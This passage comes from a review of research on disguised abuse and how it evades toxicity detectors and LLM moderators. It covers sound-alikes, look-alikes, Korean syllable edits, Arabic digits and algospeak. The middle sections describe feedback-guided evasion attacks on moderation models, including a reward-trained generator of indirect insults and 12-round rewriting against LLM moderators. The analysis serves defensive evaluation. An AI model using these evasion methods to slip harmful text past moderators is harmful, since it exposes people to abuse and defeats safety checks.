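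| RedNote comments (F1, offensive class) | Standard | 0.597 | 0.651 |

Adding pinyin changed the scores on ToxiCloakCN's sound-alikes too little to mean much. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models pinyin without any Chinese characters, which gives an idea of the noise. A sentence and its sound-alike version should have the same pinyin, and in the preprint all three open models scored exactly the same on both. GPT-4o scored 0.678 on one and 0.649 on the other with an English prompt, and 0.741 and 0.723 with a Chinese prompt. If the inputs really were identical, GPT-4o's score can vary by about 0.02 or 0.03 on the same input, which is more than adding pinyin changed it in any of the four comparisons.

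The gain on RedNote is larger. With pinyin, GPT-4o missed 125 offensive comments instead of 141 and raised 9 false alarms instead of 6. Qwen2.5-32B improved by a similar amount, from 0.627 to 0.668. But the pinyin prompt also left out a warning about homophones and emoji that was in the standard prompt, according to the appendix by Guo and colleagues. The table therefore understates the benefit of pinyin if the warning helped the models, and overstates it if the warning hurt them. Adding pinyin to the standard prompt would isolate its effect.

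Pinyin is also only a partial remedy in principle. Guo and colleagues left out the tones, which makes *sì* and *sǐ* identical, as the method requires. But a syllable such as *shi* then stands for dozens of characters, and the model still has to identify the one the writer meant.

So pinyin probably helps some models a little with real sound-alikes, and the claim that it harms all of them is wrong. But it lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.033 on unedited text with a Chinese prompt. Most comments are not disguised, so a small loss on plain text could outweigh a larger gain on sound-alikes.

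### Training on sound-alikes

Adding pinyin does not change the model. In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. They used COLD to build HED-COLD, a set of 10,000 disguised sentences.

They took replacements from the suggestions that Google's Chinese keyboard offers for a word's pinyin or wubi code. Wubi is a typing method based on a character's structure, so some of these "homophones" may be look-alikes. They also rearranged sentences and used a similarity score to discard any whose meaning had changed too much. In a manual check of a 10% sample, about 96% of the sentences kept their meaning and tone.

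They then mixed 7,000 of these sentences with 25,726 ordinary ones and trained models to give a disguised sentence the same label as its original. Nearly half of the disguised training sentences were harmless.

The most useful results come from ToxiCloakCN, because Wu and colleagues didn't build that test themselves. The table shows macro F1 after ordinary training on COLD and after training with the disguised sentences added.

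| Model | Sound-alikes, ordinary training | Sound-alikes, disguised sentences added | Unedited, ordinary training | Unedited, disguised sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.566 | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.647 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.547 | 0.718 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
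| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.701 |

Scores on sound-alikes rose by 0.07 to 0.17, while scores on unedited text rose by no more than 0.022. This is good evidence that the training taught the models something about sound-alikes in particular. Unlike pinyin with GPT-4o, the training did not lower scores on unedited text.

All six models then did slightly better on the disguised sentences than on the same sentences in plain spelling. A disguise removes information, so it shouldn't make the task easier. But every offensive sentence in ToxiCloakCN contained a listed swearword for the program to replace, and not every harmless one did, so offensive sentences may contain more replacements on average. A model that has learned to spot replacements could use them as a clue, which might explain the result.

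The results on HED-COLD's own test sentences look more impressive but are weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rose from 0.653 to 0.876 on disguised text, but also from 0.679 to 0.848 on plain text, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to disguised text. A version that Wu and colleagues trained without the sound-alike replacements still reached 0.803 on the disguised sentences. BERT, which started from a much better score, gained only 0.033 on disguised text.

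At least one row of that table can't be right. It gives Qwen2.5-3B a recall of 0.966 and a precision of 0.453. But according to the paper, 51% of the disguised test sentences are offensive, so a model that catches 96.6% of the offensive ones must have a precision of at least 0.49, even if it also flags every harmless sentence.

Programs produced the disguises in both HED-COLD and ToxiCloakCN, and Wu and colleagues didn't test their models on real comments like those from RedNote. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* that a small number of disguised examples, in the prompt or in training, can make LLMs "overcorrect" and flag many normal Chinese sentences.

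### Korean syllable blocks

Some test suites, such as Multilingual HateCheck, cover several languages, but rules for disguising words rarely carry over from one language to another because each script allows different edits. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, each with an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. In speech, a final consonant often moves to the start of the next syllable, so the same sounds can have more than one spelling. For example, 바보 (*babo*, "fool") sounds the same as 밥오 (*bab-o*), which moves the second consonant into the first block. Korean also has sets of closely related consonants that a writer can swap without confusing a native reader.

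*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* sorts such edits into five classes: changing the sound slightly, replacing letters with look-alikes, switching to another script or language, rearranging syllables and spaces, and adding symbols and emoji. The researchers derived these rules from disguised text on sites such as Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps, so they reflect how Koreans disguise travel reviews, which may differ from how Koreans disguise abuse.

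They used these rules to build a dataset called KOTOX. They took 2,294 toxic sentences, each paired with a neutral version, and disguised every pair three times, using two, three and then four classes of edit. Both sentences in a pair got the same kinds of edit. The table shows the F1 of three classifiers after training on either plain or disguised Korean.

| Classifier | Plain text, trained on plain | Disguised text, trained on plain | Plain text, trained on disguised | Disguised text, trained on disguised |
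|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (English) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

XLM-R was the best classifier on plain Korean and the worst on disguised Korean. Its earlier training in many languages did not protect it against disguises, and fine-tuning on plain Korean lowered its score on disguised text from 0.57 to 0.54. Training on disguised sentences recovered most of the loss without lowering any of the three classifiers' scores on plain text. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so new disguises could evade the classifiers more often than these scores suggest.

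After training on disguised text, HateBERT misclassified 27% of sentences that contained a sound-based edit, a lower rate than for any other class of edit. This comparison is rough, because every test sentence combined at least two classes and each mistake counts against every class in the sentence.

There is better evidence that people can read the disguised text in KOTOX than in the Chinese datasets. Three native speakers tried to restore 500 disguised sentences to normal spelling. They averaged 82 on a scale where 100 means every run of characters matches the original. GPT-4.1 reached 53 on neutral sentences after seeing five examples, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the dataset reached 36. People could still read most of this text when the models could not. Classifying a sentence is easier than restoring it, however, which is why small classifiers could score 0.85 or 0.90 without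 being able to restore the sentences.

The researchers also collected 144 disguised reviews from real websites. Training on KOTOX helped three open models restore these reviews too, but all three did worse on them than on the artificial sentences. The researchers tested only restoration on the reviews, so it is unknown how well the trained classifiers would detect toxicity in real disguised posts.

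### Digits in Arabic

Arabic speakers who chat in Latin letters use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح, which the digits partly resemble. A digit inside a word is therefore often ordinary spelling, not a disguise. Because readers know this habit, a writer can also replace ع with 3 in a word in Arabic script, which prevents an exact match but hardly slows them down.

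A rule that turns every 3 back into ع also corrupts prices, dates and phone numbers. A program also has to convert a 3 followed by an apostrophe before it converts a 3 alone, because the pair usually stands for another letter, غ.

The choice of test can hide these problems. If researchers disguise sentences with a table of substitutions and then clean them with the same table in reverse, the detector receives nearly the original text, and a high score mostly shows that the table is reversible. Real writers substitute less consistently. A detector trained on standard Arabic may also miss an Iraqi insult simply because the word wasn't in its training data. To separate the effect of dialect from the effect of disguise, a test needs each dialect sentence both with and without the digits.

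## Edits guided by a detector's feedback

Most of the tests described so far applied an edit by a fixed rule and counted how many insults got past the detector. Real abusers can keep editing an insult until a version gets through, and some researchers imitate this with a program that chooses edits by their effect on a detector's score or label.

### One try or many

A success rate means little without the number of tries allowed per insult. If each new version of an insult has a 10% chance of getting past a detector, editing every insult once gives a success rate of 10%. With *k* independent tries, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.9^*k*, or 65% after ten tries. Real tries aren't independent, because a detector that catches one misspelling of a word often catches the next, so the rate will usually rise more slowly.

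Testing several kinds of edit doesn't fully solve the problem. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) gives an example with two attacks and two test items. Each attack fools the model on a different item, so a table that lists the attacks separately shows a 50% success rate for each and makes the worst case look like 50%. But an attacker who picks the better attack for each item succeeds on both. With enough attacks, this gap can approach 100 percentage points. Goodfellow therefore recommends finding the most damaging attack for each item before averaging. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives similar advice, and adds that anyone who proposes a defence should test it with an adaptive attack, which exploits full knowledge of the finished defence.

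Even the combined figure is only a lower bound on a detector's vulnerability. An edit that gets through proves that the detector has a weakness on that text, but if all the tested edits fail, an untried one might still work. A low success rate for a fixed set of edits is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

All this assumes that the edited text is still offensive, but the synonym edits of Juarez and colleagues showed that it may not be. *TaeBench* (2024) started with 936,742 machine-edited toxic texts and kept only 28% of them after automatic quality checks. In human-checked samples, 89% of the texts were toxic before filtering and 94% afterwards, so most of the rejected texts were probably still toxic and failed for some other reason, such as garbled wording.

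### Practising on a different detector

*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) assumes an attacker who can't query a site's own detector and practises on a surrogate classifier. The researchers' program replaced influential words in a tweet with others that occur in similar contexts, stopping when the surrogate no longer classified the tweet as offensive. For one version of the attack, they also drew on deleted tweets that existing detectors had not flagged, expecting to find disguises that people really use.

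They then gave the edited tweets to other detectors. The "accuracy" they report is recall, the share of offensive tweets that a detector catches. OLID is the collection of tweets compiled by Zampieri and colleagues, and SOLID is a much larger extension of it, built partly with automatic labelling.

| Detector | OLID, caught before | OLID, points lost | SOLID, caught before | SOLID, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
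| NULI (BERT) | 61% | 11–39 | 96% | 33–54 |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69% | 27–46 | 93% | 38–69 |
| MIDAS (three neural networks) | 66% | 17–33 | 99% | 42–45 |
| Perspective | 68% | 15–34 | 97% | 39–50 |
| Word list | 54% | 12–24 | 82% | 34–49 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by "more than 50%", although no detector lost more than 46 percentage points on OLID. The two figures are compatible because the detector that lost 46 points started at 69%, so it lost two-thirds of its accuracy. On SOLID, some losses exceeded 50 points. But the abstract describes the worst cases. On OLID, the four detectors other than the word list were tested in 48 combinations of surrogate, target and attack method. Only ten of these reduced the target's accuracy by more than half, and nine of them involved vradivchev. Rusert and colleagues suspect that this detector is vulnerable because it deletes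 common function words before classifying a tweet, which leaves it with little context once an insult is gone.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the surrogate and the target were the same detector. A different target detector still classified many of the tweets correctly, though far from all.

Unguided edits sometimes did as much damage as guided ones, or more. Perspective lost 34 points on OLID when every space was removed, which takes no feedback, and it lost the same amount to the best guided attack. The five detectors lost an average of 54 points to VIPER, a program that swaps in look-alike characters, when it altered each character with a probability of 0.4. However, VIPER changes much more of the text than guided edits do, and converting its characters back to plain letters reduced the average loss to 13 points. Rusert and colleagues argue that such simple cleaning would not stop their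 own attack. This is plausible where the replacement is a real word, but they report no test of it, and some of their replacements were misspellings.

Crowdworkers rated 50 edited SOLID tweets, with three votes on each. By majority vote, 35 were easy to read, 13 took some effort and two were hard to read. Of the originals, 37 were easy and none was hard. The edited version kept the full meaning in 31 cases, part of it in 17 and none of it in two.

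So the edits hardly affected readability but changed the meaning of 19 of the 50 tweets at least slightly. The raters did not judge whether the edited tweets were still offensive. In one of the paper's examples, the program turned a vulgar order to be quiet into nonsense, and a detector that doesn't flag the result is correct. The losses in accuracy therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how often offensive tweets evaded the detectors.

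### What direct feedback costs

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often guided edits evaded detection and how often the edited texts were still hateful. They started with 120 hateful texts written by LLMs that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate, a downloadable detector, had all flagged. The ranges below cover these three detectors.

| Edit | Success rate | Still equally hateful | Average queries per text |
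|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 73–78% | 76–88% | 82–126 |
| Misspellings and synonyms | 78–85% | 85–100% | 131–194 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 88–93% | 71–83% | 456–504 |
| Synonyms that fit the context | 97–98% | 73–93% | 207–329 |
| The same, with group names protected | 85–96% | 95–100% | Not given |
| Paraphrase of the whole text | 82–94% | 35–44% | 11–19 |

Multiplying the success rate by the share of texts that are still equally hateful gives an estimate of real evasion. On Perspective, replacing words with synonyms that fit the context has a success rate of 97% and an estimate of about 71%. The program often replaced the names of groups, because the detectors rely on them heavily, and a text that no longer names a group may not be hate speech. Protecting those names lowers the success rate to 85% but raises the estimate to about 81%. Paraphrasing has a success rate of 82% but an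 estimate of about 29%. These estimates are rough, since three annotators checked only 30 texts for each attack and detector.

The number of queries needed limits who could do this, because a person who submitted 200 versions of one post would probably hit a posting limit or lose the account. Shen and colleagues therefore also ran the program against imitations of each detector, so that it had to submit only the final text to the real one. The imitations agreed with the real detectors on 93% to 96% of test texts. The program beat the imitations almost every time, but only 21% to 50% of the resulting texts got past the real detectors, which shows that two models can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still have different weak spots.

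Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the attacks on the same 120 texts and got nearly the same success rates. They also found that, for OpenAI's detector, Shen and colleagues had selected texts using a lower threshold than the one for counting evasions, so six of the 120 counted as evasions before anyone edited them. On a fresh random sample, success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average.

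OpenAI has since retired the moderation model used in the original test. Most attacks succeeded less often on its successor, a version from September 2024, with an average change of about 5 points. The success rate of the synonym attack that protects group names fell 13 points, a more meaningful improvement because that attack's successes are the most likely to still be hateful. Simple misspellings, the weakest attack, still got 67% of the fresh sample past the newer model.

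### Indirect wording with a disguise on top

The attacks above start from a finished insult and alter its words. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CITA, a system that trains a model to write new, indirect insults in Chinese and then disguises them. The model first learned to write toxic replies to online discussions. Further training rewarded replies that GPT-4o-mini failed to flag and that also scored well for harmful intent, indirectness and natural wording. Small models then applied one of four disguises: sound-alikes, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji.

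None of the seven detectors in the final test had supplied feedback during training. The attack success rate here is the share of texts independently confirmed as toxic that a detector classified as safe.

| Detector | Toxic replies | With indirect wording | With disguise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's moderation service | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu's moderation service | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
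| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 59.51% | 68.36% | 69.48% |

The average of 69.48% is the paper's main result, but the disguise contributed only about one percentage point of it. Two detectors did slightly better on the disguised text. By that stage the replies contained few openly insulting words to hide, so this result doesn't show that disguises are harmless. Even without any attack, the detectors missed between 52% and 60% of the toxic posts in five public Chinese datasets.

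The average also treats each disguised version as a separate text. An abuser who could try all four disguises and post whichever got through would succeed at least as often as with the best single disguise. On Qwen3-8B, sound-alikes succeeded 53% of the time and emoji 42%, so the published average underestimates how often such an abuser would succeed.

Three annotators with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics rated each text from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, naturalness and how likely it seemed to evade moderation. The finished texts averaged 3.97 for harmfulness. The disguise raised the evasion rating from 3.77 to 4.05 but lowered the naturalness rating from 4.20 to 3.59. The annotators agreed well, with scores of 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

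However, the annotators could consider the discussion each reply belonged to, while the detectors received only the reply. In one example, the reply says that a person who keeps nitpicking isn't discussing the issue, only showing everyone what a pointless comment looks like. Many moderation policies would allow this reply, with or without the context. Some of the 69.48% therefore probably reflects missing context or a different idea of what is toxic.

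When the model was trained for evasion alone, without the quality reward, only 9.6% of its replies were toxic, compared with 77.5% under the full reward, because the easiest way to avoid a toxic label was to stop writing toxic replies. When the evasion reward was removed instead, the average success rate against three detectors that had not supplied the training feedback fell from 59.1% to 53.1%.

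Kang and colleagues also used CITA's texts to train a detector. It averaged 91.97% accuracy on the five public datasets, against 90.83% for the same model trained on a balanced mixture of those datasets. The 1.14-point gain comes entirely from SCCD, where accuracy rose from 84.93% to 93.73%. Across the other four datasets, average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.5%. The largest drop, from 98.53% to 94.53%, was on CNTP, the dataset designed to test disguised wording. These results therefore give no sign that training on CITA's texts helps against disguises.

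### Twelve rounds against the same moderator

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used feedback from the detector under test to guide edits. They collected 5,002 evasive posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms and grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters. Abuse accounts for 1,001 posts in 42 clusters. The rest are advertising, gambling and fraud, pornography, and spam.

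For each cluster, an LLM rewrote the posts using a shared strategy. The moderator under test judged the rewrites, and the same LLM, in a separate call, compared each one with its original. The LLM then revised the strategy, keeping a revision only if it raised the cluster's score. This cycle ran for 12 rounds. Because the strategy had to work across a whole cluster, a high score means the moderator has a weakness an abuser could use repeatedly.

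The main metric, ASR@Readable, is the share of all rewrites in the set that the moderator passes and the comparison model scores at least 0.5 for preserving the harmful intent. If a moderator passes 20 of 25 rewrites but five of those have lost their harmful meaning, the score is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure how easy a text is to read.

The table shows the results for seven leading LLMs. Without rewriting, the figure is simply the share of harmful posts that the moderator missed.

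| Moderator | All posts, no rewriting | All posts, 12 rounds | Abuse only, 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

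The headline figure of 80.3% mostly concerns scams, adverts and pornography. The average for offensive language is 62.5%, the lowest of the five categories. That is still high for models of this quality, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since.

Smaller models did much worse, with three open models averaging about 96% on abuse (lower is better). Training them on 5,000 labelled platform posts barely helped. One improved from 98.3% to 94.4%, and the other two changed by less than a percentage point.

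Rewriting raised the average success rate on all posts by 42 points, but feedback accounts for only part of that increase. The baseline involved no rewriting, so the increase includes whatever a single rewrite without feedback would have achieved. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that feedback helped. Jian and colleagues don't give a baseline for each category, so these results don't show how much rewriting raised the success rate for abuse.

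The choice of posts inflates the initial miss rate of 38%. Every post had escaped a platform's moderation before users reported it, and an LLM then selected those that looked deliberately evasive. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary abuse, or even to disguised abuse in general, because the sample excludes disguises that platforms caught. The selection affects the 42-point increase less, since both measurements start from the same posts, but the increase could still be different for posts that begin in plain language.

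### Did the abuse survive?

The other major uncertainty comes from the model that judges whether harmful intent survived. It receives the original alongside the rewrite, so it can recognise a hidden meaning more easily than someone who sees only the rewrite while scrolling.

Annotators checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and found harmful intent in 84% of those the model had scored at 0.5 or higher and 77% of those it had scored lower. The 0.5 threshold therefore did little to separate harmful rewrites from harmless ones. Calling every rewrite harmful would have matched the annotators 81% of the time, while the model matched them only 61% of the time. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 272 rewrites above the threshold when the sample should have contained at most 260.

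The check doesn't establish Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their metric is a conservative lower bound on what people would recognise as harmful. If the annotators' rates hold across the benchmark, removing the rewrites that the model wrongly accepted would reduce the 80.3% to about 67%. Adding back those it wrongly rejected could then raise it to about 82%, but only if every remaining rewrite had passed moderation, which is unlikely. The rate by human judgement is therefore probably below 80.3%, though still high.

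How robust a moderator appears also depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the standard rewriter, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 48.3% on abuse, while Qwen3-32B reached 24.0% and GPT-5.5 only 1.2%. GPT-5.5 is not the weakest of these models, but across all categories it refused, added a warning or wrote something acceptable in 79% of cases. Part of the difference between rewriters may come from the judging, because the comparison model changed along with the rewriter.

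Some of the successful rewrites also worked on moderators that had given no feedback. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites from each of three moderators and tested them on the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, roughly 70% of the success rate against the original moderator. But these moderators had missed 32% to 37% of the posts before any rewriting, so rewrites made with another moderator's feedback added only about 14 to 21 points. Rewrites made with the moderator's own feedback added 36 to 41 points.

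*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score of 0%. For this reason, sites should not use its scores to choose a moderator.

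## Disguised abuse found on real platforms

Programs made most of the edits tested so far, and people made some of the others on request. Such tests can show which edits get past a detector, but not how often people disguise insults or what they write when they do. Finding that out requires real posts, and the results depend heavily on how researchers collect them.

### A count on Weibo and Reddit

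Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, a study of fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. With a set of tools called OtomeSCAN, they collected 620,045 posts from January 2024 to May 2025, 239,880 from the Chinese platform Weibo and 380,165 from Reddit. More than half came from general gaming communities, included for comparison.

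They couldn't rely on existing detectors to find the toxic posts. On a hand-labelled sample from Weibo, OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 12% of them, a classifier trained on COLD caught 20%, and Perspective caught 58% with a threshold chosen to suit that sample. So they prompted LLMs instead, using DeepSeek-V3 for Weibo and GPT-4o mini for Reddit, and asked for a short reason with each label. Words that appeared in both the reason and the post became "toxic spans". This produced 4,013 different spans in Chinese and 606 in English, which Zhang and colleagues sorted by type:

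| Type of wording | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Sound-alikes, look-alikes and symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Two-thirds of the 39.89% is slang, which usually involves no edit, so the figure is not the share of insults that people disguise. The English examples include "salty" and "simp", both in their normal spelling. Abbreviations are a borderline case because people also use them to save typing. The two remaining types are closest to the edits in laboratory tests and make up 6.8% of the spans on Weibo and 1.5% on Reddit. One example is 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") for 垃圾 (*lājī*, "trash").

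These percentages also count each distinct span once, however often people used it. If people write an insult plainly a thousand times and use three disguised spellings once each, 75% of the distinct spans are disguised, but only about 0.3% of the uses are.

The figure is higher when counting posts, with 16,700 of 24,311 toxic Weibo posts (69%) using at least one of the four types, but this again includes slang. It is also unclear which posts the 24,311 total covers, since the paper's toxicity rates imply about 27,000 toxic posts in Weibo's general otome community alone. People may also use slang for reasons unrelated to moderation. In a hand-coded sample of 379 toxic Weibo posts, 42.4% contained in-group slang, which Zhang and colleagues think may signal which group of fans the writer belongs to.

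### How the count could be wrong

Zhang and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds because the model had to recognise a post as toxic before they could analyse its wording. DeepSeek-V3 missed 20% of the toxic posts in the hand-labelled Weibo sample, often because of sound-alikes, abbreviated swearing or cultural allusions. The extraction method can also lose a disguised word if the model's reason gives its plain form, because the reason and the post then don't share that word. On Reddit, the program kept only runs of two or more letters, so it could not have found "1d10t". It shouldn't have found emoji either, but the table lists some.

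But calling the count a "lower bound" is too strong, because other errors inflate it. The spans include fan jargon such as the Chinese terms for "fan circle" and "comment control", which aren't insults in themselves and would presumably count as slang. In the hand-labelled sample, annotators judged about 16% of the posts that DeepSeek-V3 flagged to be non-toxic.

Zhang and colleagues excluded posts marked as deleted and could not collect posts that a filter had blocked before publication. These missing posts could bias the count in either direction. Disguises are overrepresented in the remaining posts if filters mainly remove plain insults, but underrepresented if users report disguised insults and moderators then delete them. The first effect is probably stronger where automatic filters do most of the moderation.

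Suppose people write 100 plain insults and 20 disguised ones, so 17% are disguised. A filter removes 80 of the plain insults and 4 of the disguised ones, which raises the disguised share to 44%. A detector then finds 18 of the 20 remaining plain insults and 8 of the 16 disguised ones, so the researchers report a disguised share of 31%. The two biases partly cancel out in this example, but without the removal rates nobody can tell which is larger on a real platform. Weibo and Reddit probably remove different things, so part of the gap between them could come from moderation.

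### Why disguised posts drew more comments

Toxic Weibo posts that used one of the four types averaged 26.76 comments, compared with 8.37 for other toxic posts, and 24.64 reposts, compared with 10.98. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evasive wording may help a post get around Weibo's limits on visibility. They go further in an appendix, concluding that moderation disproportionately misses the most visible toxic posts.

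The averages don't show this, because the two groups of posts may differ in much more than wording. A longer post has more room for a slang word and gives people more to argue about. Writers who know the slang may be more active fans with more followers. Slang probably clusters in feuds between fan groups, which attract comments however people spell their insults. A few viral posts can also raise a mean, and the paper gives no medians.

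Deletion alone could create the gap. If moderators remove plain insults once they attract attention, most of the plain insults still online are ones that few people saw. Comparing posts of similar length by the same author would remove some of these differences. To show that disguise helps a post avoid suppression, researchers would need Weibo's records of what it removed or hid.

### Spellings that people use

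In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared real spellings with laboratory edits. They gathered over 18 million texts from nine datasets and extracted more than 600,000 spellings with a program called ANTHRO. The program gives each word a code based on its sound, treating look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same letter. It then finds words that share a code and differ by no more than a set number of single-character edits. For example, "dirrrty" has the same code as "dirty" and is two edits away.

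Le and colleagues then used ANTHRO and three attack programs to produce variants of offensive words and checked how many occur in real comments. For news sites, they started from over 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments. For Reddit, they started from five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
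| ANTHRO (spellings from real texts) | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |
| TextBugger (mostly imitation typos) | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER (accented letters) | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug (homoglyphs) | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage because it returns only spellings that somebody has already written. Still, hardly anybody uses most of the other programs' variants. But the test counts only exact matches, which penalizes a program that picks from many look-alikes. People do use look-alikes, as the tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected show, so the low scores for VIPER and DeepWordBug are better evidence about their particular choices than about homoglyphs in general.

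People also edit words for effect, capitalising part of a word to bring out another word inside it, as in "democRATs", or repeating letters for emphasis. A program that edits letters without regard to meaning can lose it, as in turning "dumb" into "dub". Le and colleagues showed crowdworkers about 50 pairs of texts, one edited by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.82 for preserving the meaning and 0.71 for looking human-written. Professional annotators gave similar results (0.75 and 0.70).

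### Are real spellings harder to detect?

Le and colleagues let each program choose its edits using feedback from BERT and RoBERTa. The table covers toxic texts that the detector caught before editing and shows the share it missed afterward, averaged over three datasets. The last two columns are for text that software first cleaned by removing accents, converting look-alike characters and correcting spelling.

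| Program | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned text | RoBERTa, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 2% | under 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 99.7% | 11% | 11% |

Without the full cleaning, real users' disguised spellings were not clearly harder to detect than imitation typos. BERT did slightly better on the real spellings and RoBERTa slightly worse, partly because this version of BERT ignores capitals and RoBERTa doesn't. Cleaning made a much bigger difference, because it undid most of the accents and homoglyphs but hardly helped RoBERTa with the real spellings. Testing a cleaning step only on VIPER or DeepWordBug will therefore overestimate how well it handles what people write.

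The success rates of about 83% and 91% in the paper's abstract are for a combined attack that could also use TextBugger's edits. Real-world spellings alone succeeded less often, as the table shows.

Here too, much of the damage comes from using the detector's feedback to choose edits. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic texts. Its "precision" fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.82 as they replaced 25% to 50% of each text at random with real variants. Since all the texts were toxic, the figure is presumably recall. It fell to 0.12 under the combined attack, which chose edits by their effect. A commenter who disguises words without checking the score is probably closer to the first test, although Aggarwal and Zesch found that people pick better words to disguise than random selection would.

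Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a test set called *NoisyHate* from real variants, and report that its characteristics differ from those of earlier machine-made sets. For the preprint, *NoisyHate* (2023), crowdworkers checked the set and the researchers dropped low-quality samples. The set is useful for testing whether a detector recognizes real variants, but it can't show how often people disguise words because its samples were selected.

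Variants that people write for a study may also differ from those that arise online, as *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) warns. Its 700 examples are all about COVID-19 misinformation and use five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise made the text harder both to detect and to understand, which suggests that a writer who wants an audience should use only light disguise. But the paper used LLMs instead of human readers to measure understanding.

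### People with nothing abusive to hide

A disguised word isn't necessarily an attempt to fool a detector. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) defines an adversarial text as one that changes a model's decision, and a text perturbation as any altered version of a text, whether or not it fools a model.

Revisions are better evidence of why a writer disguised a word than the spelling alone. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes a Twitter experiment that prompted people to reconsider offensive tweets before posting them. Researchers compared the proposed tweets with the posted ones, and their codebook has a category for revisions that kept a swear word but added an asterisk, dropped a letter, respelled it or used an emoji. They counted these revisions as no less offensive than the proposed tweets.

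Many others disguise words in posts that attack nobody. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they used emoji or alternative phrases to get around moderation. People on TikTok use coded words to support others who self-harm, and write "seggs" to talk about sex. Supporters of the Palestinians post a watermelon emoji in place of the flag. This is called algospeak, and users may be responding to filtering that exists or to filtering they only imagine.

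Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) studied these beliefs in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, a survey of 627 people in the UK who post on TikTok. They asked about 13 topics, including politics, sex education, minority experiences and swearing. Users from marginalised groups often felt that TikTok had censored posts that followed its rules.

This is good evidence of a motive for coded spelling but weak evidence of filtering. The survey listed very low view counts as a possible sign of suppression, but a video can also get few views because few people like it. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers. TikTok has called such fears misplaced. Some of the complaints are probably justified, though. In an earlier survey that Ungless and colleagues summarise, Black and transgender users reported that platforms had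 removed rule-abiding posts about their own experiences, while posts removed from conservative users had more often broken the rules.

A detector that flags coded spelling could penalise people for using it to avoid filtering they believe is unfair, and so make that belief true.

### Finding only familiar disguises

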